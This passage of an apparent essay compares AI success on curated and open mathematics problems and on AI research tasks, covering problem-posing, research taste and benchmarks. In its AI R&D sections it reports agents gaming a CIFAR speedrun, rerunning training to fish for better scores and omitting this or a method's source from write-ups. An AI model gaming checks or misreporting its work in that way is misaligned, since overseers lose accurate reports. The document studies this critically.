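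Seven out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Even so, it shows that Astra's failures on Bloom's problems are not due to the lack of a published solution, because the First Proof questions had none either. Astra also produced written proofs for less than four dollars per problem, so having to write a proof is not enough to explain the Erdős result. The main remaining differences are Lean, the difficulty of the problems and the assurance that a short proof exists.

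That assurance reflects how contributors choose questions. If mathematicians try ten questions and settle six, they can submit only those six to First Proof. Contributors could make the project more informative by submitting, alongside each solved question, the most similar question they had seriously tried and failed to answer. Both questions would come from the same field and the same person's research, and referees could mark both sets of proofs in the same way.

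### Experiments that would isolate openness

Open problems may be harder for a model for two reasons that an experiment could separate. The model may search less persistently if it believes nobody has succeeded. The problems may also be harder in themselves, since those that resist known methods are more likely to stay unsolved.

A tester could measure the effect of belief by giving a model the same problems many times, randomly labeling each problem as open or recently solved on each attempt. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The model would have to solve the problems some of the time, because a label can hardly change a success rate already near 0% or 100%. Only three conjectures on Bloom's list met this condition in Astra's repeated attempts. If the word "open" reduced success from 50% to 40%, a tester would need about 390 attempts with each label to have a good chance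 of detecting the drop. Those 780 attempts would cost Astra's user about $2,800 at First Proof's cost per problem. Refereeing 780 proofs would be much harder to arrange, so the tester would probably want answers that a program can check.

A problem's history is harder to vary because nobody can make a solved problem open again, but testers can compare an open problem with a solved variant. *Formal Conjectures* includes fixed sets of 100 open and 100 solved problems, all stated in Lean, which removes the difference in format. It also places open questions beside their easier cases. For example, when its entry on Hadamard matrices was written, people had found matrices of order 4*k* for every *k* up to 166, and *k* = 167 was the first open case.

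Even these comparisons would mix openness with difficulty and contamination. The open case is probably harder than the solved ones before it, and the proof of a solved case may be in a model's training data. The library also tags each research problem as "research open" or "research solved", so a tester would have to delete the tag to hide a problem's status.

Another approach is to test models on problems that were open at their training cutoff but have since been solved. The tester then knows that the problems have solutions, and that these were not in the model's training data. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) divides 398 research-level challenges in theoretical computer science by whether they appeared before or after each model's cutoff. This helps to detect contamination, but the benchmark includes only questions that people have been able to answer.

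Bloom's list allows a rough version of the same comparison. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Astra's original run had solved two of those 17, or 12%, compared with 3% of the whole list. The 12% can only fall as others solve more of the list. So even if we exclude every problem that might be unsolvable or beyond known methods, Astra failed on at least 88% of the rest within its budget.

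This is good evidence that Astra's failures on this list were not mainly due to problems having no solution. But the result depends on who else has worked on the problems. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, other people solved three of the 87 conjectures after the model had made its forecasts, so the model had solved nine of the twelve now known to be solvable. That share, 75%, is high mainly because few others had tried the conjectures. Astra looks worse on Bloom's 17 because OpenAI's stronger model had solved many of them.

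Testers could also match curated and open problems by how long they take people. First Proof asks contributors to estimate difficulty, and a contributor to the second batch thought a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student would need two or three weeks to answer his question. The contributors of another problem spent two or three hours trying to prove that a property always held, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

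We know at best how long people have tried and failed to solve an open problem. One that people have worked on for 1,000 hours might take 1,001 hours in total or a million, so it is harder on average than a solved problem that took 1,000. Matching open and solved problems by hours would be fair only if testers recorded the hours while each problem was open, ran the models, and then waited for somebody to solve it. No one appears to have done this for a large set of problems. It would take years, though perhaps fewer now that AI systems solve so many open problems.

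### How far open problems lag behind

AI systems began solving famous open problems before the best public models had mastered the hardest curated ones. If curated tests measured skills of little use in research, the open problems might have stayed unsolved long after models mastered the tests.

| Date | Curated problems | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Every model scores under 2% on FrontierMath | |
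| July 2025 | Experimental systems solve five of six olympiad problems | |
| October 2025 | 57% of FrontierMath's problems solved at least once | |
| By February 2026 | At least five of OpenAI's ten First Proof attempts are probably correct | A few obscure Erdős problems solved with little human help |
| Spring 2026 | Best model solves 50% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4 | Unit distance conjecture disproved (20 May) |
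| June 2026 | Seven of ten First Proof problems solved by at least one system | |
| July–August 2026 | | Jacobian conjecture disproved; OpenAI's ten results |
| September 2026 | Astra solves 97.6% of Tier 4 | Navier–Stokes problem |
| October 2026 | One system solves nine of ten First Proof problems | No zeros of the zeta function beyond 7/8; 17 of Bloom's 68 problems solved |
| November 2026 | | Riemann hypothesis |

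The open problems also became more significant. In August, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom rated OpenAI's ten results above the unit distance disproof from May, which had been a much bigger surprise than the obscure Erdős problems. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis each carry a million-dollar prize.

However, the table can make the lag look shorter than it is, because its two columns measure different things. Most of the curated results are averages over a fixed set, while a famous solution to an open problem takes only one success among an unknown number of attempts. The open results also often came from unreleased models, while most of the curated scores are for public ones.

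A fairer comparison uses the same milestone for curated and open problems. An AI first solved a famous open problem in May 2026, about 18 months after models could solve hardly any of FrontierMath's research-level curated problems in November 2024. The best model reached 50% on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 in the spring of 2026. By the end of October, everyone's solutions combined had reached only 25% of Bloom's list, with no limit on cost, so the lag at the 50% mark is at least five months.

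Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The rise came in the same months as the famous solutions, so AI was also useful in ordinary research, not just in a few heavily funded attempts. However, the figures include only the AI use that authors chose to acknowledge, and part of the rise may be due to authors disclosing it more often.

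### Olympiad scores and research careers

Among people, success on curated problems predicts success in research. The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed the careers of students who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), they found that each extra point, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. A gold medallist was about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department.

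These are correlations among teenagers who were already exceptional. They don't show that training for the olympiad makes people better researchers. Talent, interest in mathematics and good teaching probably improve both contest scores and careers, and a medal may itself help someone get into a good university.

The relationship between people's olympiad scores and their publications clearly doesn't transfer to AI. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024 by solving four of the six olympiad problems, and OpenAI's model scored 35 the next year. Among people, seven more points would go with about 20% more publications, but AI systems went from almost no original results in mathematics to hundreds in the two years after the 2024 contest.

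A student who does well at the olympiad has usually also learned to concentrate, notice mistakes and keep learning, all of which help in research. But developers can train a model on far more contest problems than any student could attempt, and so raise its score without improving those other abilities to the same degree. The correlation between contest scores and research ability might therefore break down for models. Tao similarly argues that, in mathematics as a whole, solving problems used to go together with developing techniques, training students and understanding the subject, so mathematicians could treat one as a proxy for the rest. He expects these goals to diverge when AI companies optimize heavily for the one that is easiest to measure.

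So far, models that improved at contests have also become much better at solving open problems. OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model was a general-purpose reasoning model, so its score may have reflected abilities that were useful elsewhere. But there are only a handful of model families, and developers improved their training, tools and computing budgets at the same time. Agarwal and Gaule could compare thousands of human contestants with different scores. A similar study of AI would need many models that differ in their contest training but have the same research tools and computing budget.

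## Choosing and posing the question

For both the curated problems in FrontierMath and the open ones on Erdős's list, a person has already found the question, written it down and judged it worth answering. Erdős did this for most of the problems on his list, and he offered larger prizes for the ones he thought harder or more important. Bloom then picked 68 of the 652 that were still open, using what Adamczewski and Bloom call a "very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), because Bloom likes the subject as much as Erdős did. A few problems, such as number 138, could be read in several ways, and Bloom chose the reading that he thought best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest.

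All this happened before any model saw the problems. It is part of *problem-posing*, which means finding and formulating a question worth answering, rather than answering one that somebody else supplies. It depends on *research taste*, the skill of judging which questions and approaches will be fruitful.

### Presented and discovered problems

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi distinguished presented problems from discovered ones. A presented problem has a known formulation, and somebody knows a method and a solution. A discovered problem has none of these until someone supplies them. An Erdős problem falls in between because it has a formulation but no known solution.

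*The Creative Vision* (1976) reports an experiment with 31 art students. Each student chose some of the 27 objects on a table, arranged them as a still life and drew it. The students who handled more objects, and examined them more closely before settling on an arrangement, tended to make drawings that experts rated as more original. They also tended to be more successful as artists several years later. The sample was small and the subject was art, so the study is only suggestive about science. But it measured how people look for a problem separately from how well they carry out the solution.

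Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, doubted there was a sharp line between the two kinds of work. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he called a problem well structured if, among other things, it has a definite test for a solution and a fixed set of possible moves. An architect designing a house starts with neither. The architect breaks the job into smaller problems, such as where to put the stairs, and works out what the client wants along the way. Simon thought most problems start out ill structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. A conjecture stated in Lean has already been through nearly all of this preparation.

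### How a coincidence became a conjecture

An observation John McKay made in 1978 shows what the preparation can involve in mathematics. He noticed that two numbers from apparently unrelated fields differ by 1. One was 196,883, the smallest number of dimensions in which the Monster, the largest of the 26 sporadic groups, can act as a group of symmetries. The other was 196,884, a coefficient of the *j*-function, a highly symmetrical function from number theory. The question of why these numbers were so close was not on any list of open problems, because nobody had had a reason to compare them.

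Near-matches between large numbers are often accidents, so mathematicians looked for more. John Thompson found that the *j*-function's next coefficient, 21,493,760, equals 1 + 196,883 + 21,296,876, and that 21,296,876 is the Monster's next dimension. Mathematicians also chose to leave out the *j*-function's constant term, 744, which didn't fit the pattern. They could do this because changing the constant doesn't affect the function's symmetries.

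In 1979 John Conway and Simon Norton stated a precise conjecture that attached a similar function to every element of the Monster and predicted each function's symmetries. Richard Borcherds proved it in 1992 using vertex algebras, which he had defined six years earlier.

A solver given the 1979 conjecture would still have faced a very hard open problem and needed the right definitions. But other people had already noticed the coincidence, dropped the constant and formulated the conjecture.

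Daniel Litt, who sits on the editorial board of Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems, thinks finding the statement of a key lemma is often harder than proving it. In the Epoch AI interview *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he says mathematicians often make discoveries by noticing an interesting property of an example that someone else has worked out. Some of the projects he is proudest of began this way.

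In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem from his own research that he knew was true from the moment he thought of it. Stating and proving it were straightforward. The hard part was sensing that "something like" the theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He admits that readers have to take his word for this, because he never wrote out the hundreds of pages of details. A proof that looks routine to its author can turn out not to be, so the example is better evidence of where he felt the difficulty than of how hard the proof would be for someone else.

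### Who chose the problems in 2026

In the large AI efforts of 2026, people had stated nearly all the problems and usually also chose which ones the AI should try.

| Effort | Who picked the problems | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Working mathematicians and an editorial board | Notable, and a program can check the answer |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom | Interest and difficulty |
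| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort | OpenAI staff | Millennium problems and a few others of high impact |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI, which hasn't said whether people or a model drew up the list | Not stated |
| Khaitan and colleagues' geometry conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | At least a 50% chance of settling the conjecture |

OpenAI writes that its Navier–Stokes effort began after it heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. By its account, the rumour and the recent improvement in its model led it to try all the open ones. Choosing these problems took little judgement, because they were already famous and carried large prizes.

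In the last row of the table, a model chose conjectures by how likely it was to succeed, regardless of their importance. AI systems have also tried to rank problems by importance. For example, the "top 500" list that Leech and colleagues use to describe OpenAI's October results is an AI's ranking of questions that mathematicians had already asked.

Even with a famous problem, somebody has to decide which version to work on. OpenAI's September proof concerns a fluid pushed by an outside force, which the Clay Institute's official statement allows. But Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, insists that the version without a force is a different problem, expected to be much harder and more interesting. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of that version in November. When Liu wrote, nobody had independently checked it, and the two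 had not released its numerical part. Similarly, Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is in three dimensions, but Liu reports that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

Liu warns mathematicians that an AI system won't tell them whether a variant is interesting, and that experts have to judge.

### Programs that make conjectures

Computers have been producing conjectures for fifty years. Douglas Lenat's program AM, from 1976, started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for combining them and rating the results as interesting or dull. It arrived at the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna later argued that Lenat's published account did not fully explain how the program had reached its discoveries, so it is unclear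 how much of the judgment about what was interesting came from Lenat himself.

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, made conjectures about networks. It calculated many properties of the networks in its collection and looked for inequalities that held for all of them. It conjectured that in any connected network, the average distance between two points is at most the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. For three points in a row, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 4/3, and the largest such set is the two end points, with size 2. Fan Chung proved this conjecture in 1988.

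Such a program can produce thousands of true but pointless inequalities, so Fajtlowicz added a filter. The program kept a new bound only if, for at least one network in the collection, it was tighter than every bound already kept. This rule removed redundant conjectures, but mathematicians still had to decide which of the rest were worth trying to prove.

Checking whether a concept is new is also hard for a program. In the 1990s Simon Colton's program HR invented the "refactorable" numbers, which are divisible by the count of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Colton published the idea as a machine invention, but two mathematicians had already defined the same numbers in 1990 under another name.

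Language models can generate conjectures in much greater variety, and developers have used this for training. In *STP*, Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma (2025) had one model play two roles, a conjecturer that writes statements in Lean and a prover that tries to prove them. They trained the conjecturer on statements the prover could barely prove. The system eventually proved 28.5% of a large collection of contest-style statements, compared with 13.2% for the previous best method. The conjectures were useful as exercises, but the training rewarded difficulty, which is much easier to measure than how interesting a conjecture is.

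In other projects, people pose the main question and AI helps find the answer. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, describes one such project from start to finish. The mathematicians studied a network made of all the orderings of the numbers 1 to *n*, where two orderings are linked if swapping two numbers turns one into the other. They asked how large a hypercube (a cube generalized to more dimensions) this network contains. For *n* = 4 there are 24 orderings, and 16 of them form a four-dimensional hypercube. The mathematicians found the question interesting partly because small cases like this one had produced hypercubes they did not expect.

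The mathematicians decided to search for short Python programs that construct hypercubes, and scored each program by the average size of its hypercubes for *n* from 10 to 50. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly modifies the best programs so far, found one overnight that did much better than anything they had. Nobody understood why it worked, so the mathematicians spent several days turning it into a construction that people could follow, whose dimension grows like *n* log *n*. They could also see that this was close to the best possible, because a hypercube of dimension *d* has 2^*d* corners and can't have more corners than there are orderings. For *n* = 10 there are 3,628,800 orderings, so *d* is at most 21.

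AlphaEvolve solved the part of this project that could be scored. People noticed the phenomenon, asked the question, chose the kind of object to search for and worked out what the answer meant. Williamson adds that AlphaEvolve does not perform as well in many other cases.

Quanta Magazine reported in April 2026 that some algorithms had come up with conjectures, proved them and checked the proofs with little human help, and that some AI results were as good as work in professional journals. But Litt said early in 2026 that models failed "basically" every time when asked to keep looking for interesting examples in algebraic geometry, because they couldn't work through such an example. He thought this might change soon. Models have since become much better at working through hard mathematics, so his observation may well be out of date. The UCLA survey by Jiang and colleagues, whose senior authors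 include Tao, still lists generating conjectures and concepts as one of five priorities for future research.

### Tests of research taste

Most tests of taste have been in AI research itself, where a new idea can be tried within weeks. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals written by 49 specialists in language processing with proposals a language model wrote on the same topics. A second, overlapping group of specialists rated the proposals without knowing who wrote them. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI proposals scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84.

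For a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 specialists to carry out randomly assigned proposals. Each specialist spent more than 100 hours on a proposal and wrote a short paper. When reviewers rated the results, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and the AI's advantage disappeared. Even experts' ratings of a proposal are therefore weak evidence that the idea is good.

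Predicting which idea will work may be easier for a machine than coming up with good ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from papers and tested whether language models could predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on about 6,000 such pairs and able to search earlier papers was right 77% of the time. OpenAI's o3, without this training, did no better than chance. On a set of questions about language processing, human experts scored 48.9%, about what guessing would give, and the trained system scored 64.4%.

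This is good evidence that a model can learn one part of taste from records of what worked. The part is narrow, because someone had already proposed both ideas, thought them worth testing and chosen the benchmarks. The experts also did so badly that the comparison may reflect how hard such outcomes are to predict more than it reflects the model's judgement.

Testing whether a question is *interesting* is harder because only people's opinions can settle it. In *Interesting Scientific Idea Generation using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn had more than 100 research group leaders rate over 4,400 AI-generated project ideas in their own fields. Both a small network trained on the ratings and a language model not trained on them could predict to some extent which ideas the scientists would like. In mathematics, *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues,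 2025) compared models' judgments of problems with those of ordinary volunteers and olympiad contestants. The models' judgments of which problems were interesting broadly matched people's, but their reasons matched much less.

All these tests used models from before AI began solving famous open problems. Nobody seems to have published a similar test in which mathematicians rate a mix of research questions posed by their colleagues and by the strongest models of late 2026.

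### Is posing a separate ability?

The argument that choosing questions is a separate ability from solving them rests on how models learn. Developers can reward a model for a correct answer or a proof that Lean accepts, but no program can check whether a question was worth asking. Published papers are also a poor guide. Liu points out that they contain finished proofs but leave out the intuition behind them and the failed attempts. They also leave out questions that mathematicians considered and dropped. So a model could become far better at solving problems while learning little about choosing them.

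One reply is that proving a hard theorem requires posing many smaller questions. Liu's proof-writing agents do this explicitly. One of them, Rethlas, has instructions to construct toy examples, look for counterexamples and propose ways to split a problem into subgoals. It can pursue several plans at once. If they all fail, it looks for common obstacles and uses them to make new plans. A later system, Pharos, found a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry after working for 20 hours without human help. GPT-6 Astra, the model Pharos uses, had failed to find one without Pharos, even with an expert's guidance.

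Liu helped build these systems and selected the examples, so the examples don't give us a success rate. People also wrote the instructions in Rethlas, which describe the habits of working mathematicians. But in an example from OpenAI's October release, a model abandoned a subgoal that had occupied specialists. According to Leech and colleagues, the problem of whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's argument, still unconfirmed when they wrote, doesn't need such a definition.

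This reply is convincing about lemmas, and it weakens the idea that AI can't pose questions at all. If Litt is right that finding a key lemma is often harder than proving it, a model that proves hard theorems must already have some of that harder skill. However, a lemma can be tested by whether it helps prove the theorem. McKay had no theorem to prove, so he couldn't test his coincidence this way.

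A second reply is that a system that solves problems with little effort doesn't need taste, because it can try everything. Litt partly agrees. He says mathematicians often leave an idle question alone because even a simple idea takes a few days to try. If AI makes such attempts almost effortless, he thinks an automated search for interesting examples would be a "really big deal", even if the system was less capable than a typical professional.

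Trial and error runs into difficulty when the few interesting results have to be separated from many dull ones. Suppose a system generates 10,000 conjectures and settles them all for $2 each, about what a typical attempt cost Jenne and colleagues, for a total of $20,000. Suppose also that ten of the results are interesting. A judge that recognizes 90% of the interesting results and wrongly approves 5% of the others will approve nine interesting results and about 500 dull ones. Mathematicians would have to read more than 50 papers for each interesting one. If the judge wrongly approved only 0.5% of the dull results, about 50 would get through, and mathematicians would have to read six or seven papers for each interesting one.

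In this example, making the solver ten times cheaper would save $18,000, but only a better judge would reduce how much the readers have to read. Generating more candidates may also help less than it seems, because models repeat themselves. When Si and colleagues had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on one topic, only about 200 were distinct.

Being able to solve problems easily could still improve how a system judges new conjectures. It could assume each conjecture and measure how many other open problems it then solves, or how much it shortens known proofs. Mathematicians value results partly for such consequences, and a program can count them. This method might have flagged an important lemma, but it probably wouldn't have flagged McKay's observation in 1978, because the observation had no consequences until other people had turned it into a conjecture and built a theory around it.

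The two replies therefore cover different parts of problem-posing. Models can already find useful subgoals when they have a theorem to prove, and they are increasingly able to test ideas more cheaply than any human can. There is little evidence yet about whether they can recognize a worthwhile question without a target theorem or a list of known problems to guide them.

### What remains after a problem is solved

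Choosing a question also involves deciding what would count as a satisfactory answer. In his lecture on mathematics and AI, Tao starts from the simplest possible goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and adds to it each time he finds that it leaves out something mathematicians want. He ends with five stages:

1. Somebody or something generates a proof.
2. People or programs verify it.
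3. Somebody explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand.
4. Mathematicians digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result becomes part of the definitive theory of its field, in the form that textbooks teach.

He thinks only the first was ever an explicit goal. The others mostly followed without being pursued when proofs were scarce and the person who found one usually understood it. Now AI-generated proofs can accumulate at every stage. By August the Erdős problem site had dozens of them. For a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for the proof, and some of the people who submitted proofs said they were not qualified to judge. The Riemann proof passed the second stage within a day of its release and is still in the third.

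AI may get much better at explaining proofs, but Tao warns that an explanation can be too smooth. When people write up a proof, they often include an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark at the places they found difficult, which helps readers see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through it. Tao finds that AI-written proofs discuss trivial steps at length and treat the new ideas hurriedly or obscurely.

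The fourth stage depends on other people, so authors and their tools can encourage it but can't complete it. Liu likewise thinks that the people who come to understand an AI-assisted proof and explain it to others contribute more to human understanding than those who used the AI to find it.

In the last stage, which Tao considers the slowest and most valuable, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one and connect it to neighbouring results. Much of this involves posing problems again, since they have to find better definitions and decide which details to drop. Earlier mathematicians worked this way to produce the orderly theories that today's models learned from.

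## What the two kinds of problem say about AI doing AI research

Mathematicians want to understand why an answer is right, but an AI company will usually accept a training method that works even if nobody understands why. The leading companies hope that AI systems will take over much of *AI R&D*, the research and engineering that people do to improve those systems. Results from mathematics help predict how that will go only to the extent that improving an AI system resembles solving a precisely stated problem whose answer a computer can check.

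### Which parts of AI R&D resemble curated problems

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. These tasks differ in much the same ways as mathematical problems do. The table compares a few typical tasks on the three properties that vary most.

| Task | Is the target known to be reachable? | Is there a quick score? | Does someone supply the question? |
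|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a published result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixing a bug in training code | Nearly always | Yes, if there are tests | Yes |
| Beating a speed record for training a small model | No | Yes, within seconds | Yes |
| Inventing a better training method | No | Only after hours or days of training | Usually |
| Designing a test for a new ability | No | No, experts have to judge it | In part |
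| Deciding what to work on next | No | No, the result may take months | No |

OpenAI's best-known example belongs near the top of the table. In July 2026 the company announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol worked out the training configuration, selected the GPUs and ran the training script from a "fairly underspecified prompt". Still, OpenAI had post-trained many models before, so it knew the job could be done and how to tell when Sol had done it.

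Speed records are open problems with a very good verifier. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes an attempt to beat the 1.98-second record for training a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Nobody knew whether a faster method existed. With a budget of 100 million tokens, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to improve on the record. Claude Fable cut the time to 1.828 seconds with a technique that reduces the resolution of the data. It also exploited loopholes in the task, sometimes knowingly, so people had to regrade its solution to determine how much of the speed-up was real.

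### Rebuilding what people have already built

Most tests of AI R&D use problems that people have already solved. SWE-bench, for example, consists of bugs in real software that programmers had already fixed. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on it, which is about as high as possible because some of the test items are faulty. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from published studies and requires it to reproduce their results. Sayash Kapoor, one of its creators, declared it solved in December 2025, after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 95%. Automatic grading had given the model only 78%, and manual corrections to the grading raised the score to 95%.

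PaperBench is harder because the agent gets the paper but has to write the code from scratch. When OpenAI released it in April 2025, the best model earned 21% of the marks on twenty machine-learning papers. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD earned 41% after 48 hours. The models tested are now very old, so their scores are mainly useful as a starting point.

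RE-Bench, from 2024, is partly curated and partly open. Each of its seven tasks, such as making a piece of GPU code run faster, comes with a working but mediocre solution and a way to score improvements. The designers used a better solution of their own to set the scale, but a solver could go beyond it. The best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

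A newer project, OpenRSI, gives agents influential training recipes developed by people as a starting point and scores their improvements with fixed verifiers. It is still a preview, but its budgets show how expensive realistic tests are. One run of its pre-training task uses 18,432 hours on an H100 GPU, which at $2 an hour would cost about $37,000. That is as much as 120 attempts at an Erdős problem under Adamczewski and Bloom's limit of $300 per attempt.

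### A better method that Epoch knew about

Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes closer to testing invention. Epoch asked agents to develop a new post-training technique and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). SDPO has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes.

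Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and instructions to beat a strong existing baseline. The agents had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

Sol's best method appeared at first to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But it slowed training, and when Epoch compared the methods after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from older techniques that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

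Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance could produce a higher score. Fable 5 noted that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned it only in passing, and Sol's write-up left it out.

Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look effective, because training is noisy. If the method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten runs will on average look about 1.5 points better than the method really is. In mathematics, by contrast, Lean rejects a wrong proof no matter how many times someone submits it.

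InnovationEval is a curated test. Epoch knew that people had already found a better method and how large its gain was. The agents' failure is therefore more informative than a failure on an open problem, because the target was known to be achievable. If they had succeeded, the result would have been less informative than a success on an open problem, because in ordinary research nobody knows whether the baseline can be beaten.

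The target was also demanding because it was a published method, and researchers mostly publish the ideas that worked. Most capable people given the same baseline and the same 3,000 GPU-hours would probably have fallen short of SDPO too. A score of 15% is good evidence that these models couldn't reliably produce a successful paper, but it doesn't show that they did worse than a typical researcher would in a typical month.

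By the time Epoch finished, newer models were available that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, without saying where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these three models matched the original result, so a lack of ideas was not their only problem. Epoch will need a fresh paper for each generation of models, much as First Proof needs fresh questions.

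### Two questions with no score

In the "shadow evaluations" by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no score to raise. One question was how the personas of language models (the characters they can adopt) are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it can handle.

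The agents ran on Opus 4.8, with GPUs and full web access. They carried out hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents didn't. The researchers who wrote the original papers still rejected both submissions because the experiments were poorly justified, the conclusions didn't follow and the writing was hard to understand.

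The agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to those the human authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Lean would reject a proof of a conjecture that relied on the same reasoning, but no program stops an agent from writing an unjustified conclusion in a machine-learning paper.

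Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget for model use. Both had good reason to think their papers were poor, since their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviewer made many of the same criticisms as the experts, but it mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers might be able to use their verdicts to train models. These two cases don't show that AI reviewers can tell the difference, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done equally well.

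Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents started with exciting claims and gave them up when the evidence contradicted them, whereas the agents in Epoch's test fished for higher numbers. One possible reason is that Epoch's agents had a number to raise. The studies used different models and only a few runs, so this is only a guess, but the CIFAR-10 attempt fits this pattern.

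The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a very small sample. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced nearly all the same failings, so they were not unique to one model. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and the result may not hold for them.

As in Epoch's test, people had already found an answer, so the agents didn't fail because the questions were impossible. The two studies disagree about the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues found it satisfactory, while Owen and Bye consider carrying out ideas a bottleneck. Getting an experiment to run is easier than getting a new training method to work well, which can depend on many small choices, and this may explain the disagreement.

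### Designing tests and choosing questions

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has more recent evidence on tasks that depend on judgement. It is known for its "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original data this length doubled every four months, which would multiply it by eight in a year.

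*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes a task in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. Newsroom America adds that newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

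*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that received one or two sentences about a research area, chose its own question and wrote a full paper. AI reviewers considered its papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. The verdicts are weak evidence because nobody had calibrated the reviewers against human decisions, but they agree with METR's finding that judgement lags behind execution.

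Models also do worse on everyday work than their benchmark scores suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

### The argument from mathematics

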